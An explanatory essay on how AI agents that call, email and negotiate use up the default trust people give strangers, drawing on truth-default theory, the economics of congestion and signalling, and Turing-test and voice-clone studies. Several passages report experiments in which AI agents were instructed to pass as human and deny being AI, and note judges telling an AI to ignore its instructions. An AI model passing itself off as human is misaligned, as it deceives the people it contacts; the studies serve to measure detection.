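# How AI Callers, Emailers and Negotiators Use Up the Trust People Extend to Strangers

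## What do people assume about a stranger who calls or writes?

Background trust is the trust that people extend by default to a stranger who calls, writes or bargains. It rests on the assumptions that the stranger is human, is accountable and acts in good faith. AI agents, which carry out tasks over several steps without a person approving each one, can now make phone calls, write emails and negotiate prices. They can benefit from background trust without meeting these assumptions, and people who discover this may become warier of everyone on the same channel, including humans. Researchers disagree about how much trust is at risk and how much of it was wise to extend in the first place.

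When a caller asks a dog groomer what it costs to wash and clip a spaniel and whether Friday is free, she assumes that a person with a spaniel is on the line, that this person will leave a name and turn up on Friday, and that the question isn't a rival's way of collecting her prices. So she stops work on a busy afternoon and spends three minutes quoting a price, checking the diary and explaining why a matted coat costs more, though the call hasn't earned her anything yet.

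Google now makes automated calls to local businesses to ask about prices and availability on behalf of people searching for a service (Search Engine Journal, 2025). Google lists pet grooming among the uses. The customer gets the answer by email or text. Google records the calls, avoids calling late at night, and stops if the business asks it to, even during a call. The calling system is an AI agent, and the customer is its principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for.

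When Google calls groomers for a customer, the only assumption that clearly fails is that the caller is human. A real customer wants the price, and the company responsible for the call takes complaints. But groomers can perhaps assume a little less good faith, because someone who spends half an hour calling six of them personally probably means to book with one, while someone who uses Google only has to tap a few times. Each groomer still spends three minutes on the call.

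### What held the assumptions up

Until recently a conversation needed a person at each end, and people's time is expensive. A recording could deliver a message to thousands of homes, but it could not answer questions. A voice that responded sensibly was therefore good evidence that a person had thought the call worth making. People could assume something similar about written messages. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, describes the assumption as "if a message says it comes from Alice, Alice decided to send it". That assumption no longer holds when AI assistants write and send email under their owner's name, and the recipient has no way to tell.

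Accountability depended on knowing the other party's name and on the prospect of dealing with them again. The Cato Institute's *How Markets Produce Trust* describes the usual safeguards: a tenant leaves a deposit, a manufacturer offers a guarantee, and the courts hear claims for harm. Reputation also matters, since customers can hold a business to its promises by taking their custom elsewhere and telling others why. These safeguards were always weaker between complete strangers, and many people assumed an accountability they could not have enforced. Microsoft Research's *Rethinking trust in direct messages in the AI era* notes that emails, texts and calls often carry important matters between people with no prior connection, and that holding anyone to account for a malicious message is slow and mostly impractical.

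People could assume good faith partly because shame and the law discouraged lying. A caller caught in a lie feels embarrassed, and one who lies for money may be sued or prosecuted. Both deterrents depend on the other two assumptions, because a caller must be human to feel embarrassed and traceable to face legal action. Nobody can shame software, and the person or company it acts for can be shamed or held liable only if the recipient can trace the call to them.

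### Truth-default theory

Few people go through such reasons when the phone rings. Timothy Levine, who teaches communication at the University of Oklahoma, summarizes his work on deception in *Truth Default Theory*. He argues that people are honest unless they have a reason not to be, and that listeners believe what they hear unless something triggers suspicion. Without a trigger, listeners do not even consider that the speaker might be lying.

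The idea goes back to an experiment that Levine ran as a graduate student with Steven McCornack, published in 1990. They made some participants suspicious, but even the most suspicious group still tended to believe. Levine first attributed this to lazy thinking. He later came to see the tendency as useful and, at a colleague's suggestion, replaced the word "bias" with "default".

Laboratory results since then have been consistent. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled more than 200 studies in which people sorted true statements from lies. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* reports that these people were right 54 per cent of the time overall, 61 per cent for truths and 47 per cent for lies. They knew that some of the speakers would lie, whereas people outside the laboratory usually have no such warning. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine,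 2021) gives an example from psychologists' own practice. Researchers often have an assistant pose as a participant, and the real participants almost never suspect it, so their detection rate is near zero, well below the 54 per cent in the lie-detection studies. The planted assistant is a closer parallel to an AI caller than the lying speaker is, because the deception concerns who is talking. A good ear for voices doesn't help someone who never wonders whether the caller is human.

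Believing every message is more accurate than judging each one if enough messages are honest. In the laboratory, people correctly judge 61 per cent of honest messages and 47 per cent of lies. Let *p* be the share of messages that are honest. If those rates held everywhere, people who judged each message would be right 0.61*p* + 0.47(1 − *p*) of the time, and people who believed everything would be right *p* of the time. Believing everything is more accurate when *p* exceeds about 0.55. In daily life, *p* seems to be far higher. When 632 people reported their lies over 91 days, lies made up about 7 per cent of their communication. Most were white lies, and a few prolific liars told the majority. At that rate, people who believed everything would be right 93 per cent of the time, and people who judged each message about 60 per cent.

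Whether it makes sense to trust a stranger also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Levine limits the advantage of trust to settings where most people are honest and being duped does little harm. If believing a true message gains *g* and believing a false one loses *l*, belief is worthwhile only while *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*l*, where *p* is the probability that the message is true. When a caller asks a groomer about spaniels, *l* is three minutes, so the groomer can keep believing callers even if many of them are idle. When "the bank" calls and asks for a passcode, *l* may be someone's savings. If the loss is a hundred times the gain, belief stops being worthwhile once about one such call in a hundred is false.

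The other complication is where *p* comes from. *Nonverbal cues to deception* cites older figures in which 14 per cent of emails, 27 per cent of face-to-face interactions and 37 per cent of telephone conversations contained some deceit. These rates look much worse than 7 per cent, though a long conversation may count as deceitful because of one fib. More importantly, both sets of figures describe people's everyday dealings, and the mix of honest and dishonest calls that reaches a particular phone can be quite different. One dishonest caller with a dialling machine can place more calls in a day than a whole town of honest people. It may then no longer be worthwhile to believe what arrives on a channel, even though people in general are as truthful as ever.

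### Is belief really a default?

The main objection to Levine is that people's tendency to believe others may be a guess based on experience, which they revise when circumstances change. Chris Street (2015), in *ALIED*, short for "adaptive lie detector", divides a listener's evidence into evidence about the particular statement, such as a confession or a known motive, and general evidence, such as the belief that most people tell the truth or that salespeople often lie to the listener. When the particular evidence is weak, as it nearly always is, listeners rely on the general kind. Because most people are honest most of the time, the result looks like built-in trust.

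Several findings support Street's view. Police officers, who expect lies, lean towards disbelief. People who can answer "unsure" show less truth bias than people who must choose, which suggests that part of the bias is guesswork. Disbelief can also come as quickly and easily as belief, which is hard to reconcile with any theory in which doubt has to overcome a default. In a later experiment, participants learned how far they could rely on four behavioural cues, and then heard either that most speakers would lie or that most would tell the truth. What they had heard guided their judgements when the cues were worthless, but hardly affected them when the cues were good. Street also objects that the term "trigger" is too loose, since Levine's list of triggers is open-ended and anything that leads to disbelief can count as one after the fact.

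Other researchers doubt that people are so trusting to begin with. *Epistemic vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) proposes that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, and that communication would not have stayed worthwhile without them. Hugo Mercier, a co-author of that paper, went further in Reason's *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, arguing that people are, if anything, too hard to influence. The largest body of data supporting this side comes from research on news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 experimental articles with 194,438 participants in 40 countries, and found that people erred towards scepticism, as they were better at rating false news as false than at rating true news as true. However, judging a headline is different from answering a phone call, and the participants had instructions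 to rate accuracy, so the result is weak evidence of how people respond when nobody has asked them to judge what they hear or read.

Street's account seems to explain better how trust in calls and messages from strangers changes, while Levine's seems to describe better what that trust is like while it lasts. If suspicion needs a trigger, as in Levine's account, people will keep believing an AI caller that sounds ordinary, whatever they have read about such callers. If trust is an estimate of who tends to use a channel, as in Street's, people will trust all unknown callers less as bad calls multiply, even the honest ones, but that trust could recover if the calls improved.

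### How it differs from other kinds of trust

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), analysed trust as a relation in which one person trusts another with something valued. People may trust an old friend, whose conduct they have seen for years, with a secret or a child, while they trust an unknown caller, with whom they have no history, with a few minutes and perhaps a piece of information. The political scientist Robert Putnam, quoted in Philanthropy Roundtable's review *Bowling with Strangers*, distinguishes "thick trust" in people we know from "thin trust in the anonymous other". Baier's examples of trust in strangers include asking the way in a foreign city and falling asleep on a train. She compared a climate of trust to air, which people notice only when it becomes scarce or polluted.

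Trusting AI as a tool is different from trusting a caller. By the definition in *Why we believe chatbots* (Jaidka and Cai, 2026), a user who trusts a chatbot is ready to believe its answers and use them unchecked. That user has chosen the chatbot and knows what it is, whereas the groomer did not choose Google's caller. She has to decide whether to give it her time, and that depends more on who sent it than on how accurate it is. Baier also distinguishes trust from mere reliance. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and if he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them. People rely on software in much the same way, but they expect some minimal good will from a caller and may feel cheated when they learn that no person was there to feel it.

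Background trust also differs from what pollsters measure when they ask whether "most people can be trusted". They are asking for an opinion about people in general, and someone can think well of others yet never answer a call from an unknown number. Putnam reports in *Bowling Alone* that agreement in the United States rose from 66 per cent during and after the Second World War to a peak of 77 per cent in 1964, before a long decline.

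### Why so much depends on it

The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1972 that virtually every commercial transaction has an element of trust in it, and two years later he called trust a lubricant of the social system. He observed that being able to rely on other people's word saves a great deal of trouble, but that this reliance is hard to buy, because anyone who has to buy it already has doubts about the purchase. The groomer who quotes a price over the phone is relying on the caller's word. If she wanted proof of the caller's name, dog and intentions first, the enquiry would cost her more than the haircut earns.

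Putnam makes the same point about whole societies. He uses the term generalized reciprocity for people doing things for others without expecting anything specific back, confident that someone will do as much for them later. He argues that a society that works this way is more efficient than a distrustful one, just as money is more efficient than barter, because nobody has to balance each exchange on the spot. He also describes how diamond dealers avoid relying on trust in strangers. Because diamonds offer extreme opportunities for fraud, dealers cluster in close-knit ethnic communities where gossip travels fast. This works well for members of the community but makes trading harder for honest newcomers who have no family in the business.

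### Automated contact that people want

Calls and messages can be automated without being deceptive. A robocall is a call made with an autodialler or with an artificial or prerecorded voice. Many robocalls are lawful and welcome, such as a clinic's appointment reminder or a bank's alert about an odd card payment. The clinic's recording does not pass for a live person, and it names the clinic and refers to a real appointment. Spam is unsolicited messages sent in bulk; some of it is fraud, but much of it is only advertising. A social bot is an automated account that takes part in social media as if it were a person, and it is the only one of the three that involves pretence by definition.

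People can distrust even wanted messages when they resemble unwanted ones. Microsoft Research gives the example of a bank's email asking a customer to check the security settings on an account. The request is genuine, but the customer's first reaction is to ignore the message because fraudsters send emails that look just like it.

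## How can one sender's automation cost everyone else trust?

When customers ignore a bank's genuine email because fraudsters send similar ones, the fraudsters have harmed the bank. Economists call this kind of harm to a third party a negative externality. Phone calls are the simplest example because people usually have to decide whether to answer before they know who is calling or why.

### The decision to answer

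The rule for when to believe a message also applies to answering the phone. Let *p* now be the share of a woman's calls from unknown numbers that she would want, *b* the value to her of a wanted call, and *c* the harm to her, in lost time and irritation, of an unwanted one. On average she gains by answering if *p*·*b* > (1 − *p*)·*c*, which means *p* must be above the threshold *p*\* = *c*/(*b* + *c*).

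The sociologist James Coleman (1982), in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, gave the same rule for trust in general and compared trusting someone to placing a bet. One of his examples is a London banker who took a call from a Norwegian shipowner on a Friday afternoon and arranged £200,000 for him within minutes, without a contract. The banker made a point of knowing about his clients, while someone looking at an unknown number has only a rough sense of *p*.

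If a wanted call is worth $4 and an unwanted one costs $1, the threshold is 1/(4 + 1), or 0.2. In an ordinary week the woman gets 3 wanted calls and 7 unwanted ones, so *p* is 0.3. Answering them all gains her $12 and loses her $7, a net gain of $5. Then ten companies each start making one unwanted automated call to her a week, and *p* falls to 3/20, or 0.15. Answering every call would now gain her $12 and lose her $17, so she stops answering. She loses her $5 a week, and the three wanted callers can no longer reach her, although they call just as they did before.

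At 12 unwanted calls, *p* is exactly 0.2 and the woman neither gains nor loses, on average, by answering. Until then, each extra call costs her a dollar but doesn't affect the wanted callers, because she still answers. With a thirteenth, answering loses her money on average, so she stops, and none of the wanted callers can reach her. Honest callers may therefore get little warning that a channel is about to stop working.

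The change is more gradual across a whole population because people have different thresholds. Someone waiting for a hospital to ring might value that call at $99, so she should answer even if just over one call in a hundred is wanted. A person whose friends all text might stop answering after a few unwanted calls.

### Why nobody stops at twelve

If one company made all the unwanted calls, it would have a reason to stop at twelve, since the thirteenth would make the other twelve useless. But the calls come from many companies. Suppose a call costs one cent to place and earns five cents on average if answered. The company that places the thirteenth call will probably make four cents, because the woman hasn't yet noticed that calls have got worse, and most of the damage falls on other callers. Holding back wouldn't protect the company's future calls, because another company can place the thirteenth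 call instead.

*Information Congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2008) treats a recipient's attention as a common property resource, like a fishery open to anyone. In its model, people open only some of their messages and choose at random because they cannot judge a message from the outside. If a household opens 10 of the 20 letters it gets, each letter has a one-in-two chance of being opened. A firm that makes $2 from an opened letter will then send one as long as postage is below $1. If postage fell to ten cents and many other firms could also make $2 from an opened letter, the number of letters would rise to 200, and the household would still open only ten. (In the full model, later senders earn less than earlier ones, so the increase would be smaller.) When people cut back on what they open, Anderson and de Palma write, "good goes out with the bad". They note that 46 per cent of bulk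 mail in the United States went unopened.

Recipients add to the problem. The woman who stops answering weighs her own gains and losses but has no reason to count what the three wanted callers lose. She may therefore stop answering sooner than would be best for her and those callers combined.

Cheap sending isn't always harmful. Anderson and de Palma find that when recipients read everything they get and would happily read more, senders send too little and a subsidy would help. A groomer with few bookings would probably welcome more automated enquiries. The harm begins when people receive more than they are willing to read. A small charge per message can then lead them to read more, provided that the senders it deters are the ones with least to offer. Van Zandt (2004), in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, points out that such charges shift the work of screening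 to senders, who already know what their messages contain.

### When effort stops being informative

Automation can reduce trust even if the number of messages stays the same. A costly signal is an act that is informative because it would take insincere or less able senders too much effort or money. The idea goes back to *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), and economists have mostly applied it to education, where a degree can be evidence of ability if less able people find it harder to get one.

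A carefully written letter can work in the same way. A tailored letter might be worth $10 to any applicant because it improves their chances of getting the job. Writing it might take $5 worth of effort for someone who understands the work and $15 worth for someone who doesn't. Only the first applicant will write one, so the letter helps the employer judge who understands the work. If software reduces the effort to $1 worth for both, both will send one, and the letter will no longer help the employer tell them apart.

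In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) used second-hand cars to explain what can happen next. Suppose half the cars are good and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and half are bad and worth $4,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will offer at most the average, $7,000. An owner who values her good car at $8,000 keeps it, so the cars left for sale are mostly bad, and buyers learn to offer less. Economists call this adverse selection.

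Honest callers can leave in the same way. With 3 wanted and 7 unwanted calls, answering was still worthwhile. If two of the three wanted callers give up because they keep reaching voicemail, *p* drops to 1/8, and the woman should stop answering even though she gets no more robocalls than before.

*The End of Trust* (Zafar, Nemecek and Ayday, 2026) applies both ideas to fraud. Fraudsters used to have to choose between spending weeks convincing a few people and sending crude messages to millions. With AI agents, they no longer have to choose. The paper predicts that honest users will withdraw from marketplaces, freelance boards and rental sites, and suggests that hearing about fake listings may be enough to put people off. Its figures don't test this prediction. For instance, it cites a rise in reported US losses to job scams from $90 million in 2020 to $501 million in 2024, but that rise began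 before AI agents were in use, and the figures don't separate scams that used AI from those that didn't.

### What happened to job applications

Better evidence comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a short proposal and a price. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used the site's internal records to study how employers responded once AI could write the proposals. They looked at about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, roughly in the middle of that period. In April 2023 the site added a tool that wrote a proposal at the click of a button, and employers could not see who had used it.

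To measure how well each proposal fitted the job, the two economists had a language model score it on nine questions, such as whether the freelancer had read the details of the post. The five questions about tailoring counted double. A proposal that was nearly identical to another by the same freelancer got no credit for tailoring. On a sample of proposals, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other. The economists measured effort as the time between a freelancer first opening the job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

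Before ChatGPT, freelancers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it better, and freelancers hired on the strength of well-tailored proposals were more likely to finish with a five-star rating. Making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67. By the spring and summer of 2024, that figure had fallen to $14.85, while the value of a similar difference in reputation on the site had risen from $27.96 to $46.24.

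Employers had good reason to change their minds. Proposals written with the site's AI tool scored an average of 11.9 out of 18 for tailoring, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and the higher-scoring AI-written proposals tended to have taken less time. Tailoring no longer predicted a five-star result. Time spent still did, but employers couldn't see it and could no longer infer it from the proposals.

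Congestion also grew, with applications per job rising from 28.9 to 62.7. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers considered about 12 applications per job before ChatGPT and about 17 afterwards, so an applicant's chance of being considered fell by about 14 percentage points. The congestion model predicts a similar drop.

Comparing the market before and after ChatGPT cannot isolate the effect of AI on signals, because AI may also have changed which jobs employers post and how well freelancers do them. The economists therefore built a model of the market from data before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information and everything else stayed the same. In the simulation, employers hired freelancers in the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. The average winning bid fell by 5 per cent. Able freelancers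 who charged a lot did worst, with a fall of 24 per cent. Employers came out roughly even, because lower prices made up for weaker hires, while freelancers as a group lost about 4 per cent of their surplus.

These simulated losses are probably larger than the real ones so far. In the simulation, proposals are worthless, whereas real employers in 2024 still placed some value on tailored ones. The market also kept working. Employers filled jobs at 97 per cent of the earlier rate, and freelancers completed them at 99 per cent of the earlier rate. These rates don't measure the quality of the work, but they are hard to reconcile with a general collapse of trust.

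Experiments show a smaller effect, and the opposite effect in one group. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT, then asked employers and investors to judge how expert the writers were. Access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4 to 9 per cent and their demand for costlier evidence, such as background checks, by 6 to 9 per cent. Among writers from countries where English is not the main language, however, ChatGPT helped experts much more than novices, and evaluators became more accurate. This may be because it helped experts who struggle to write in English show what they know. ChatGPT therefore makes pitches less informative mainly when it helps weak candidates at least as much as strong ones.

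### Deception and volume

An AI agent can exploit each of the three assumptions by deceiving people. If it passes for a person, it gets the patience people show to someone who is giving up their own time. If it gives a false company name, it exploits the assumption of accountability, because the recipient believes she could complain, but the fraudster can switch to another name tomorrow. If it invents a reason for the call, it exploits the assumption of good faith. Each time, the recipient would have acted differently had she known the truth, so honest labels would help when senders use them.

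A sender can deceive readers about who wrote a message even when everything in it is true. Monperrus argues that once assistants send email under their owners' names, the rational response is to distrust everything. The answering rule doesn't support a conclusion that strong. If Alice's assistant writes to arrange a meeting that Alice wants, the email is still worth reading. Readers should give up on assistants' emails only when too few of them reflect a real interest on the owner's part.

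Volume can do similar damage even when every caller says it is an AI, names a real customer and asks an honest question. Suppose that people looking for a dog groomer used to ring three and book one, so that one enquiry in three led to a booking. With an AI caller, they can ring thirty and still book only one. If a booking earns the groomer $20 and a fruitless enquiry costs her $2 of time, she breaks even at one booking in eleven enquiries. She should therefore take the calls when one in three leads to a booking, but not when only one in thirty does.

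Holding these callers accountable would not solve the problem, because none of them has done anything wrong. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communications*, by Loder, van Alstyne and Wash, traces this kind of waste to first contact, when senders don't know who would welcome their messages and so use up the attention of people who don't want them.

### Accurate distrust and needless distrust

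A woman is right to stop answering her phone when 17 of her 20 calls are unwanted. A fall in trust can therefore be accurate, in which case the harm comes from the calls that justified it. Some of the trust that people lose was never justified, because fraudsters and time-wasters were already relying on it. But the earlier trust in tailored proposals on Freelancer.com was well founded. Galdin and Silbert estimate a correlation of 0.55 between a proposal's score and the freelancer's ability.

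Distrust can also go further than the facts warrant. Coleman thought this likely when people base their opinions on one another's. He recalled the sociology department at Columbia University in the early 1950s, where professors saw little of the graduate students and relied on colleagues' views of them. A student's reputation would climb as each professor's praise encouraged the next, then collapse when one of them saw a disappointing piece of work. News of AI scams could spread similarly, since someone who hears about the same fake call from three friends may think there were three calls.

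Not answering also makes it harder to learn when calls have become worth answering again. If the ten automated calls stopped, answering would again be worth $5 a week to the woman in the example, but she would find out only if she picked up the phone or checked her voicemail. People could therefore keep distrusting unknown callers long after the reason for it is gone.

Unknown calls often don't look alike, though the simple model assumes they do. Suppose the phone company labels 8 of the woman's 17 unwanted calls as likely spam, and she ignores those. Then 3 of the remaining 12 calls are wanted, and answering those 12 is worth $3 a week. Even a filter that misses more than half of the unwanted calls can restore her reason to answer. But if it also labels one of the wanted calls as spam, only 2 of the remaining 11 are wanted, and she should stop answering again.

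Employers on Freelancer.com paid more attention to applicants' reputations. Galdin, quoted in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, suggests live interviews and tests for more valuable jobs, or hiring someone for the first tenth of the work before offering the rest. These methods take more of everyone's time than reading a proposal did. Reputation also doesn't help people who have none yet, and freelancers who had never been hired on the site sent about a fifth of the later applications.

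Coleman observed that people who withdraw trust in one place tend to put it somewhere else. In Poland, for example, the trade union Solidarity grew quickly after the public lost faith in the party and the government. People who ignore unknown callers may likewise rely more on friends' recommendations or on a platform that vets its members. Much useful contact would then continue, but strangers with nobody to vouch for them would find it harder to get people to listen.

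Several findings would count against the idea that automation depletes background trust. If honest strangers got as many replies as before on a channel where automated contact had multiplied, recipients would evidently still be able to pick them out. If replies fell just as much on channels with little automation, the cause would more likely be a change in habits, such as a preference for texting. If replies recovered quickly once unwanted contact fell, that would suggest trust depends on current conditions and had suffered little lasting damage, although more honest calls would still have gone unanswered in the meantime because of other people's calls. The Freelancer.com study cannot settle these questions, because it has no comparable market unaffected by AI. A stronger test would be to send the same honest message to similar people who receive different amounts of automated contact, and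 count how many reply.

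## Can people tell when the other party is a machine?

The woman who stopped answering her phone had to treat all unknown callers alike because she couldn't tell them apart. If she could recognise a machine within a sentence or two, she could hang up on it and give human callers the same patience as before. Each unwanted AI call would then take only a few seconds of her time. In recent experiments, most people could not tell a machine from a person in text, and results for voices are mixed.

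### Undisclosed AI teammates

Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, put AI agents into small online teams without telling the human members. They recruited 786 paid participants through the research site Prolific and placed them in groups of three for ten minutes of live text chat. Groups ranked items salvaged from a plane crash in winter, debated whether a driverless car should sacrifice its passenger, or invented a film plot. Some groups were all human, and others had one or two AI members with names such as Kevin or Stuart. The researchers told the agents to write short, casual messages with some spelling mistakes, and to deny being an AI if anyone asked. The agents also posted at irregular intervals, as people do.

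After the chat, participants said whether each teammate was human or AI, or chose "not sure". They made 1,572 judgements.

| Teammate | Called AI | Called human | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (685 judgements) | 31.7% | 52.3% | 16.1% |
| Human (887 judgements) | 27.6% | 55.8% | 16.6% |

The researchers measured how well people told AI teammates from human ones using a statistic called sensitivity, or *d*′. It is the difference between how machine-like AI teammates seem on average and how machine-like humans seem, measured in standard deviations. The formula is *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of AI teammates that people call AI, *F* is the share of humans they call AI, and *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Here *d*′ is roughly −0.48 + 0.60, or 0.12.

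The exact *d*′ was 0.117, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.007 to 0.257. For someone who doesn't lean towards either answer, a *d*′ of 0 means being right half the time, 1 means 69 per cent and 2 means 84 per cent. A *d*′ of 0.117 means 52 per cent, and the top of the interval means 55 per cent. Participants may have had a slight ability to spot AI teammates, but too little to be of much use.

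Participants rated AI teammates a little lower than human ones for humanness (5.10 out of 7, compared with 5.40) and for trust (5.22, compared with 5.47). But half of the AI agents had instructions to be blunt and dismissive. The supportive agents scored 5.57 for trust, slightly above the humans, so the blunt agents' behavior probably explains the gap in trust.

The chats contained enough evidence to identify the AI. Yan and colleagues trained a statistical model on them, and in groups with one AI among three, it identified the AI 95.3 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time for guessing. The agents used fewer function words, such as "the" and "of", than people did, and had a more varied vocabulary, a more positive tone and a more conversational style. People don't count function words while chatting, but software can add up small differences across everything a teammate wrote.

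Participants guessed which teammates were AI from their speed, their fluency and whether they sounded scripted. They were more likely to call fast repliers AI, although speed did not reliably distinguish AI from human teammates in the mixed groups. They also took a conversational style as a sign of a human, but the agents were more conversational than the humans.

The software had advantages that people lack. The researchers trained it on chats in which the AI teammates were labeled, then tested it on agents that followed the same instructions. It might well miss an agent given different instructions.

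### Turing tests

Yan's participants had no warning during the chat. People might do better if they knew a machine was present and could question it, as in the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 284 students and online workers and analysed 1,023 games. In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person.

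Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real human in 73 per cent of games when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who used slang. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56 per cent of games with the same persona. Without the persona, the figures were only 36 per cent for GPT-4.5 and 38 per cent for LLaMa. Judges picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23 per cent of games. Whether people can spot an AI therefore depends a good deal on whether its operator wants it to pass for human.

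Longer conversations did not solve the problem. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports a repeat with 205 new people and 15-minute conversations, in which the newer GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finns to do better, because AI models learn from much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. Their 36 games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Judges correctly identified the human in 17, mistook ChatGPT 5.2 for the human in 16 and were undecided in 3. Thirty-six games are too few to rule out a moderate ability to tell the two apart. Judges did worst when they relied on language, often because they took slang as proof of a person. They did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal life or tested for known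 weaknesses of language models.

Jones and Bergen's judges mostly made small talk, and questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective for telling people from machines. Judges who typed nonsense, or told the other party to ignore its instructions, were right most often. Few judges tried this, and it would seem strange to a customer.

Software again did better than people on the same conversations. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, took 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's games and tested how often various programs could pick the conversation with a human from each pair. GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, was right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the original judges. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78 per cent of the time overall, but only 59 per cent when the AI had a persona. Recipients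 usually have only one conversation to judge, though, which is harder than choosing between two. On single conversations, GPTZero's accuracy fell to 77 per cent.

### Voices

People have trouble telling cloned voices from human ones in short recordings. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played 50 people 40 human voices and 40 clones, each reading one sentence. A commercial tool had made each clone from about four minutes of a real speaker's recordings. The clones could sound as real as the humans, but the researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, which may have taken away useful clues. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners mistook a clone for the original speaker about 80 per cent of the time and recognised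 an AI voice as AI about 60 per cent of the time.

Listeners in two later experiments did worse than chance. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested listeners on 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls. They often thought the human recordings were artificial, and they relied on pauses and expressiveness, which speech software can increasingly imitate. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the parts of recordings that they thought were synthetic. They did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech, yet they rated its quality differently from that of real speech, so they apparently heard a difference without realising that it meant the speech was synthetic.

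The result was different for spoken conversation in *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested systems that respond to speech with speech. Judges took the most convincing system for a human 37.8 per cent of the time in English and 36.6 per cent in Chinese, compared with 86.7 and 70 per cent for real speakers. Unlike a recorded clip, a caller has to reply sensibly and at the right moment as well as sound like a person. The systems included older models such as GPT-4o, so newer ones may be harder to spot. People who believe a caller is human also may not do what the caller asks.

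### When nobody mentions AI

All these experiments asked people at some point whether they were dealing with a machine, which real callers don't do. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, looked at what people assume when nobody raises the possibility. They asked 647 American adults to imagine getting an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note from a friend or an application for a job as a nanny. ChatGPT had written all the emails. Some participants read that Alex had written the email alone, some that AI had written all of it, and some that either was possible. The rest read nothing about AI. Everyone then rated Alex on sincerity, intelligence and eight other qualities.

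On a combined scale where 0 is about average, Alex scored 0.39 among people who believed Alex had written the email, −0.94 among people who knew that AI had written it, and 0.43 among people who heard nothing about AI. This last group judged Alex much as they would have judged a known human writer, as Levine's truth-default theory would predict when nothing triggers suspicion.

People who knew that either a person or AI could have written the email gave Alex 0.13. If they were averaging the scores they would have given had they known which it was, they saw about a one-in-five chance that AI had written it. Zhu and Molnar call their impressions overly positive, noting that 46 per cent of participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. That figure counts everyone who used AI at least once, so it doesn't show how many messages AI writes. On average, participants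 had used it for messages on 2.25 of the 14 days, or 16 per cent, so one in five may have been a sensible guess. The people who heard nothing about AI, and seem not to have considered it, provide better evidence of misplaced trust.

Dolan (2026), in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, describes a second experiment seven months later, with 654 people and new messages, including a texted apology and a dating profile. The results were the same, and heavy users of AI were no more suspicious than anyone else. In both experiments, people imagined the situation and had nothing to lose. Alex was a real person within the story, so readers who trusted the email misjudged the effort behind it but could still hold Alex to what it said.

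Molnar adds in an article for a general audience, *Most People Do Not Realize When a Personal Message They Receive* (The Conversation, 2026), that people in some places may already be too suspicious, most obviously at universities. Dolan reports that Molnar thinks some instructors see AI in work that may be entirely human, and that he points to lawsuits over students whom colleges failed or expelled on suspicion of using AI.

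### People taken for machines

People can therefore mistake a machine for a person or a person for a machine. Yan's participants took 27.6 per cent of their human teammates for machines. Players in a 2023 online game had already misjudged 27 per cent of their human partners, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). In another early test, described in *Who are you?* (2026), judges recognised only 66 per cent of the real people as human. In Jones and Bergen's games, a judge who chose the AI made both mistakes at once, because that choice also meant rejecting a real person.

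When people mistake an honest caller for a machine, that caller gets less patience and goodwill because others use AI. A patient may hang up on a receptionist who rings to confirm an appointment. Yan's findings suggest that people who reply quickly or sound scripted are most likely to be mistaken for machines, and a call-centre worker may do both.

If most callers are human, most of the callers people suspect will be human too. Suppose that one caller in ten is an AI and that people judge callers as accurately as Yan's participants judged teammates. Out of 1,000 callers, they would suspect 32 of the 100 AIs and 248 of the 900 humans, so nearly nine in ten of the suspected callers would be human.

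Jones, quoted in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, says people should be much less confident that strangers they meet online are human. That advice is reasonable, but people who rejected strangers because of such doubts would reject humans almost as often as machines. With a *d*′ of 0.117, people suspicious enough to reject 80 per cent of machines would also reject about 77 per cent of humans.

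### Would stakes, time or practice help?

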